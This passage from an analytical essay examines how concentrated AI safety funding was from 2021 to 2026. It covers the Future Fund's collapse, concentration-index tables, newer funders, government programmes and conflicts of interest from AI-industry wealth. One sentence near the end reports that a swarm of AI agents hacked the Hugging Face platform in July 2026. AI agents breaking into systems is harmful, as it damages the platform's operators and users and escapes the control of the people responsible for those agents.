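Other funders filled some of the gaps. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…* reports that, after the withdrawal, The Navigation Fund promised to sustain the insect-welfare work of the research organisation Rethink Priorities through 2026, but that other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It suggests that Rethink Priorities also lost significant money for research on digital sentience, but calls this estimate speculative. Open Philanthropy said in a statement published by EA Funds that it had supported other grantmakers partly to guard against its own "blindspots".

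Habryka, by contrast, said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his work on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which he saw as ways to bring in more donors. He said he stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy cut Lightcone's funding for everything except LessWrong. Another commenter thought it natural to leave Jaan Tallinn to fund these schemes, since money from Open Philanthropy would not have made them more independent. Habryka did not think that view was crazy, but he had wanted help with running costs, not money to give away.

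Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. When FTX arrived, he wrote, "it felt like plurality was happening", and he became fixated on the problem again once FTX was gone. This suggests that the Future Fund's brief existence also did harm by making the search for more donors seem less urgent. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) describes a major turn towards supporting other donors, which began in earnest only in 2024.

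More funders can also do harm. One commenter argued that FTX's rapid spending had paid for some bad projects and damaged the reputation of people who had nothing to do with those projects. This is a reason to want funders to be careful as well as numerous, but it does not show that a single funder's rejections are usually right.

The premise about agreement is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. If *n* people make equally large errors with a correlation of *c* between any two of them, their average is about as reliable as that of

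*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

independent people. For 20 researchers and an invented correlation of 0.3, the answer is about three. Researchers who read the same reports, work in the same offices and answer to the same funder could easily have correlated errors, although nobody appears to have measured the correlation.

Researchers can still judge arguments without counting how many people accept them, and Open Philanthropy did seek out disagreement. Before either contest, it had paid for outside reviews of its main reports on AI. But a reader who writes as nostalgebraist pointed out that some reviewers had been highly critical. One economist put the chance of explosive economic growth at practically zero. Holden Karnofsky nevertheless came away more convinced that this could be the most important century in history. Nostalgebraist thought outside experts would be more willing to enter the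 Future Fund's contest if its staff explained why the earlier criticism had not persuaded them.

Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, answered that he had published a response to every review. He thought nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound too negative, since several objected to the precision of his estimates without saying whether they were too high or too low. This is a reasonable defence of the reports, but both the reviews and the 2023 contest left the funder to decide whether its critics had succeeded. The Future Fund's superforecasters would have made part of that decision instead.

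### ChatGPT as another cause

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Any change in AI safety research from 2023 onwards could therefore have come from the loss of the Future Fund, the sudden interest in language models, or both. In October 2023, one commenter on the contest results wrote that hardly anyone outside AI companies and a few small communities had taken AGI seriously until a few months earlier.

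The two explanations predict somewhat different effects. Losing the Future Fund should mainly have hurt people who had relied on it or would probably have won its support. ChatGPT should also have changed the priorities of people with secure funding, and of governments and companies that had never dealt with FTX. A general move from mathematical theory to experiments on language models is therefore better explained by ChatGPT. The loss of the Future Fund better explains cases where a researcher lost a regrantor and found no other funder.

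Good Ventures' withdrawal is hard to assign to either cause. Moskovitz wanted to devote more of his limited attention to AI safety "in this period of time", which suggests that AI's new prominence helped to push out smaller fields. The Future Fund might have taken on some of these fields if it had survived, but this is far from certain. When a reader asked in 2022 why its mission did not mention non-human minds, it answered that it cared about them but focused on humanity's path as the best way to help them. Language models would also have drawn its attention, as its grant to Ought suggests.

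## How concentrated the funding was, from 2022 to 2026

The collapse of the Future Fund made AI safety dependent on Open Philanthropy again, but only briefly. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy supplied 86% of the main funders' money in 2022, about the same share as in 2021. Its share fell to 57% in 2023, when SFF gave much more and Open Philanthropy gave less. By 2025 it had risen to about 72%, because Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, had greatly expanded its AI grants. The sources for these figures define AI safety differently, so small year-to-year changes mean little.

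### The concentration index

The largest funder's share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. Economists who study competition often use the concentration index, also called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which takes every share into account. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the funders' shares of the total, the index is

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

The index *H* equals 1 when a single funder provides all the money. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equally large funders that would produce the same index. For example, if one funder gives 80% of the money and two others give 10% each, *H* is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. The effective number is about 1.5, although there are three funders.

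Because the index squares each funder's share, small funders have very little effect on it. The LTFF supplied about 5% of the money in 2023, and leaving it out would lower that year's effective number of funders only from 2.1 to 1.9. That small drop understates how much losing the LTFF would have mattered to an independent researcher who needed $30,000. The index also counts funders as separate even when one finances another or when they would make similar decisions.

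| Year | Funders counted | Largest share | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy, SFF, LTFF | About 87% | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 2022 | The same three and the Future Fund | 62% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2022 | The same three only | 86% | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | The same three | 57% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2024 | The same three | 79% | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | Nine sources | 57% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
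| 2025 | The same three | 92% | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | Eight funders | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2026 (forecast) | Thirteen funders | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |

### Before and after the Future Fund

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2021 at $81.7 million. For the other two funders, the running totals in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* set a rough limit. An early version of the overview says SFF had given about $30 million to AI safety, including $7 million in 2022 and $13 million in its first round of 2023. That leaves $10 million for 2019, 2020 and 2021 together. The LTFF can have given at most $2.7 million before 2022. Even if both had given all of this in 2021, Open Philanthropy would have supplied 87% of the total. (If the $30 million left out the 2023 round, the lowest possible share would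 be 76%.)

Open Philanthropy's share depends heavily on whether large single gifts are counted. Counting MIRI's two 2021 cryptocurrency donations as separate funders lowers it to 71%. Adding the Future of Life Institute's $665 million would lower it to about 10%. The table leaves these gifts out because few researchers could have applied for any of that money in 2021.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million, the Future Fund promised $32 million, SFF gave $7 million and the LTFF gave about $5 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the total was 62%, and the effective number of funders was 2.1. Without the Future Fund, the share rises to 86% and the effective number falls to 1.3. This difference is the best evidence for the common claim that the collapse made funding less diverse, although the field already depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its money while the Future Fund was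 open.

The Future Fund's $32 million is the least certain of these figures. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* could trace only $18.7 million to named grants. Using that figure instead would make Open Philanthropy's share 70% and the effective number of funders 1.9. The paper treats this sum as paid, although the published grants were only commitments.

Open Philanthropy's total for 2022 probably includes some of the rescue funding. Its November grants to ARC and the Center for AI Safety totaled $6.4 million. If it made them only because of the collapse, its share in a normal year would have been 60%.

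### SFF's large year

SFF gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than four times as much as the year before. The $23 million increase was more than two thirds of what the Future Fund had promised the field. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million and the LTFF $4.3 million, according to the later version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The effective number of funders therefore returned to 2.1, where it had been with the Future Fund.

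The recovery was less complete than this suggests, because total funding had fallen from $117 million to $80 million. The index improved partly because Open Philanthropy gave $27 million less. If it had given $73 million again, its share would have been 68% and the effective number 1.8. Researchers don't benefit from a lower index when it falls because the largest funder gave less. SFF also made relatively large grants, mostly to organisations, so it didn't replace the regrantors who had found individuals to fund.

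Some of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy too. To avoid counting those gifts twice, the overview subtracts them from Open Philanthropy's total, which credits them to the LTFF. In 2023 they came to $3.1 million, or 46% of the LTFF's grants. Moving the same proportion of the LTFF's AI grants back to Open Philanthropy raises Open Philanthropy's share to 60% and lowers the effective number to 2.0.

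Including the companies' $32 million in spending as a single funder would make a larger difference, raising the effective number of funders for 2023 to 3.1, but outside researchers could not apply for this money.

A table in the comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a total of $111.2 million for 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. The NSF money was part of a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to pay for. The effective number of funders is 2.8 if all the sources in the table are counted, but falls to 1.5 if only the three funders used for 2023 are included.

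The same table gives SFF's 2024 total across all causes as $19.9 million, while SFF's website shows $41 million. The smaller figure may leave out some rounds or grants made between rounds. If AI received the same proportion of the larger total, the three-funder result would be 1.9 instead of 1.5.

Even Open Philanthropy's figure for that year varies with the definition. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives about $28 million for technical safety, Open Philanthropy reported $40 million for technical research, and the $63.6 million covers AI safety more broadly.

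### Coefficient Giving's growth

In July 2022, before the collapse, the analysis *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* fitted a straight line to the funder's past giving. The line rose by $9 million a year and reached $105 million in 2025, but the actual figure was three to four times as high. In its bulletin on AI safety funders, Manifund counts $409 million from Coefficient Giving out of a total of $566 million. That is a 72% share, and it makes the effective number of funders 1.8.

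The $409 million includes $85 million from a fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving has said that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. SFF's total needs a similar correction, since *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) finds that only about $29 million of its $34 million went to AI. With both corrections, the share is 70% and the effective number is 2.0.

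Other errors make Coefficient Giving's share look too low. The $351 million doesn't seem to include work on AI policy, and the public database omits some large grants. A comment on *Historical EA Funding Data* (2025) suggested that as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks was missing at the time. Coefficient Giving has since added many grants, but its true share could still be above 72%.

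This concentration had little to do with FTX. A surviving Future Fund would have had to give AI safety about $250 million in 2025, nearly eight times what it promised in 2022, to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half that year. Given its ambitions, it might have grown that much, but only if its founders' fortune had been real.

Other funders were growing too, and together they gave $157 million in 2025, more than the four main funders combined, including the Future Fund, had given or promised in 2022. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turned down therefore had more money to try for elsewhere, even though the index was worse than in 2023. But about two thirds of the $157 million came from funders that mostly look for grantees themselves, so someone they had never heard of could not simply apply.

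Funding was less concentrated by number of grants than by dollars. Coefficient Giving made 232 grants in 2025, Manifund funded 144 projects, SFF made 88 grants, Schmidt Sciences 27 and the LTFF 20. On these figures alone, the effective number of funders is 3.1. In 2026 BlueDot Impact will probably be the largest funder by this measure, with more than 1,200 grants by November. Those grants totaled only about $9 million, and BlueDot gets part of its money from Coefficient Giving.

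### The newer funders

Manifund's forecasts for 2026 imply a total of about $1.85 billion, with 54% from Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
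| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds; it also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Several donors |
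| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | $10 million | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor |
| BlueDot, Manifund and the LTFF or its successor | $7 million | $23 million | Mixed |

Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019 and formerly called Polaris Ventures, are older than the Future Fund. They are missing from the figures for 2021 to 2023, so those figures make the field look more concentrated than it was. Astralis works mainly on AI safety in Europe and Asia, including cooperation with China, so it also funds work in places where the older funders were less active.

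The forecast is sensitive to guesses. An earlier version of Manifund's bulletin implied a 56% share for Coefficient Giving and an effective number of 2.6 funders, compared with 54% and 3.0 in November. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, so its share of AI money alone may be lower. On the other hand, several other funders' figures are only plans. Longview's $200 million comes from recruitment material that it has since taken down.

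The OpenAI Foundation matters most here, because if none of its expected $250 million arrives, the effective number falls from 3.0 to 2.4. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber attacks. By November it had not published a list of them. Such plans can fail without a bankruptcy. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund finds no sign that the money appeared, and the promise is no longer on the fund's website.

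Moskovitz's money now also reaches the field through funds that Coefficient Giving does not control. He supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Adding this and his contribution to Lightcone Commons to Coefficient Giving's total, and removing BlueDot to avoid counting some of its money twice, gives a share of 56% and an effective number of 2.8. The share slightly overstates his and Tuna's role, because Coefficient Giving has other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from these other donors in 2025.

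AI Safety Camp is an example of why the route money takes to a grantee matters. Open Philanthropy had declined to replace the camp's FTX money. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed grants to the camp from Tallinn and Moskovitz, of which $137,000 apparently came from Moskovitz, the donor behind Open Philanthropy. Measured by source of money, the camp had come to depend on him. But SFF's evaluators had made their decision separately from Open Philanthropy, which the index cannot measure.

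### Government money

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* argues that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The largest amounts it counts are about $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. It also counts $36.5 million for Canada's institute, $20 million for the NSF and $19.7 million for Australia's institute. Two American programmes and the EU's AI Office bring the total to about $339 million.

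The comparison between government programmes and philanthropic grants is misleading. Much of the British figure is a £100 million budget announced in 2023 for a government taskforce. The taskforce had to pay its own staff from that budget, whereas philanthropic grants mostly pay people outside the funder. Government programmes also last for several years. Although Coefficient Giving gave more in 2025 alone than all of these programmes together, the dataset has no annual total for it after 2024.

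Government money is still a useful addition because a fall in one donor's fortune doesn't affect it. Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical programme survived partly because of government funding. But governments change their priorities, and some of their programmes also take money from the same private sources. The backers of Britain's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences.

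### Wealth from AI companies

Critics of the new funding can argue that the field is replacing its dependence on one couple with dependence on the AI industry. If several funders hold shares in AI companies, a fall in the value of those shares would reduce all their budgets at once, a danger similar to the one FTX exposed.

The size of this dependence varies with what counts as AI wealth. The OpenAI Foundation, whose money comes directly from an AI developer, accounts for about 13% of the 2026 forecast. If fortunes made at Facebook and Google also count, because their parent companies now develop AI, the share is around 70%. By that broader definition, the dependence was already evident in 2022, when Open Philanthropy lost money on Meta shares.

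Even if FTX had been sound and kept its stake in Anthropic, the field's two largest funders would both have relied on technology shares, because the Future Fund's donors would have become richer as Anthropic did.

A conflict of interest is harder to fix than a volatile budget. A donor whose fortune rises with an AI company's value has a reason not to fund work that could slow the company down, such as campaigns for strict regulation. Such a donor can also make independent scrutiny less credible. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI turned to Redwood Research after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood gets money from Coefficient Giving. Outsiders would have less reason to trust an investigator whose main donor owned part of OpenAI.

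Several funders have taken precautions against conflicts of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies that it thinks will help with safety, it and Good Ventures donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that neither profits from decisions about AI policy. Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

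AI wealth also has some advantages as a source of funding. It belongs to many people at rival companies, who disagree about safety and have no common bank account that could fail as FTX did. Donors or grantees can also sell shares early, as MIRI did with its cryptocurrency. The timing may help too, because AI shares should be worth most when AI is advancing quickly and safety research is most urgent. This timing argument is weaker for researchers with salaries to pay, since their work would still be needed after a market crash.

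For technical research, I think these advantages outweigh the risk, provided donors sell some of their shares and pay grants early. Companies usually want their models to behave as intended, so their interests often match the researchers'. Those interests often differ on regulation and outside audits, where money from other sources is worth more than its share of the total suggests.

New donors may not bring new judgement, however, because many have no staff to assess research and Coefficient Giving is expanding its advice to them. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* names staff time as the main limit on its own growth. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says most of the new capital is held up because there are very few advisers. It estimates that one new grantmaker would probably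 direct more than $30 million in the first year, about as much as the whole Future Fund promised to AI safety.
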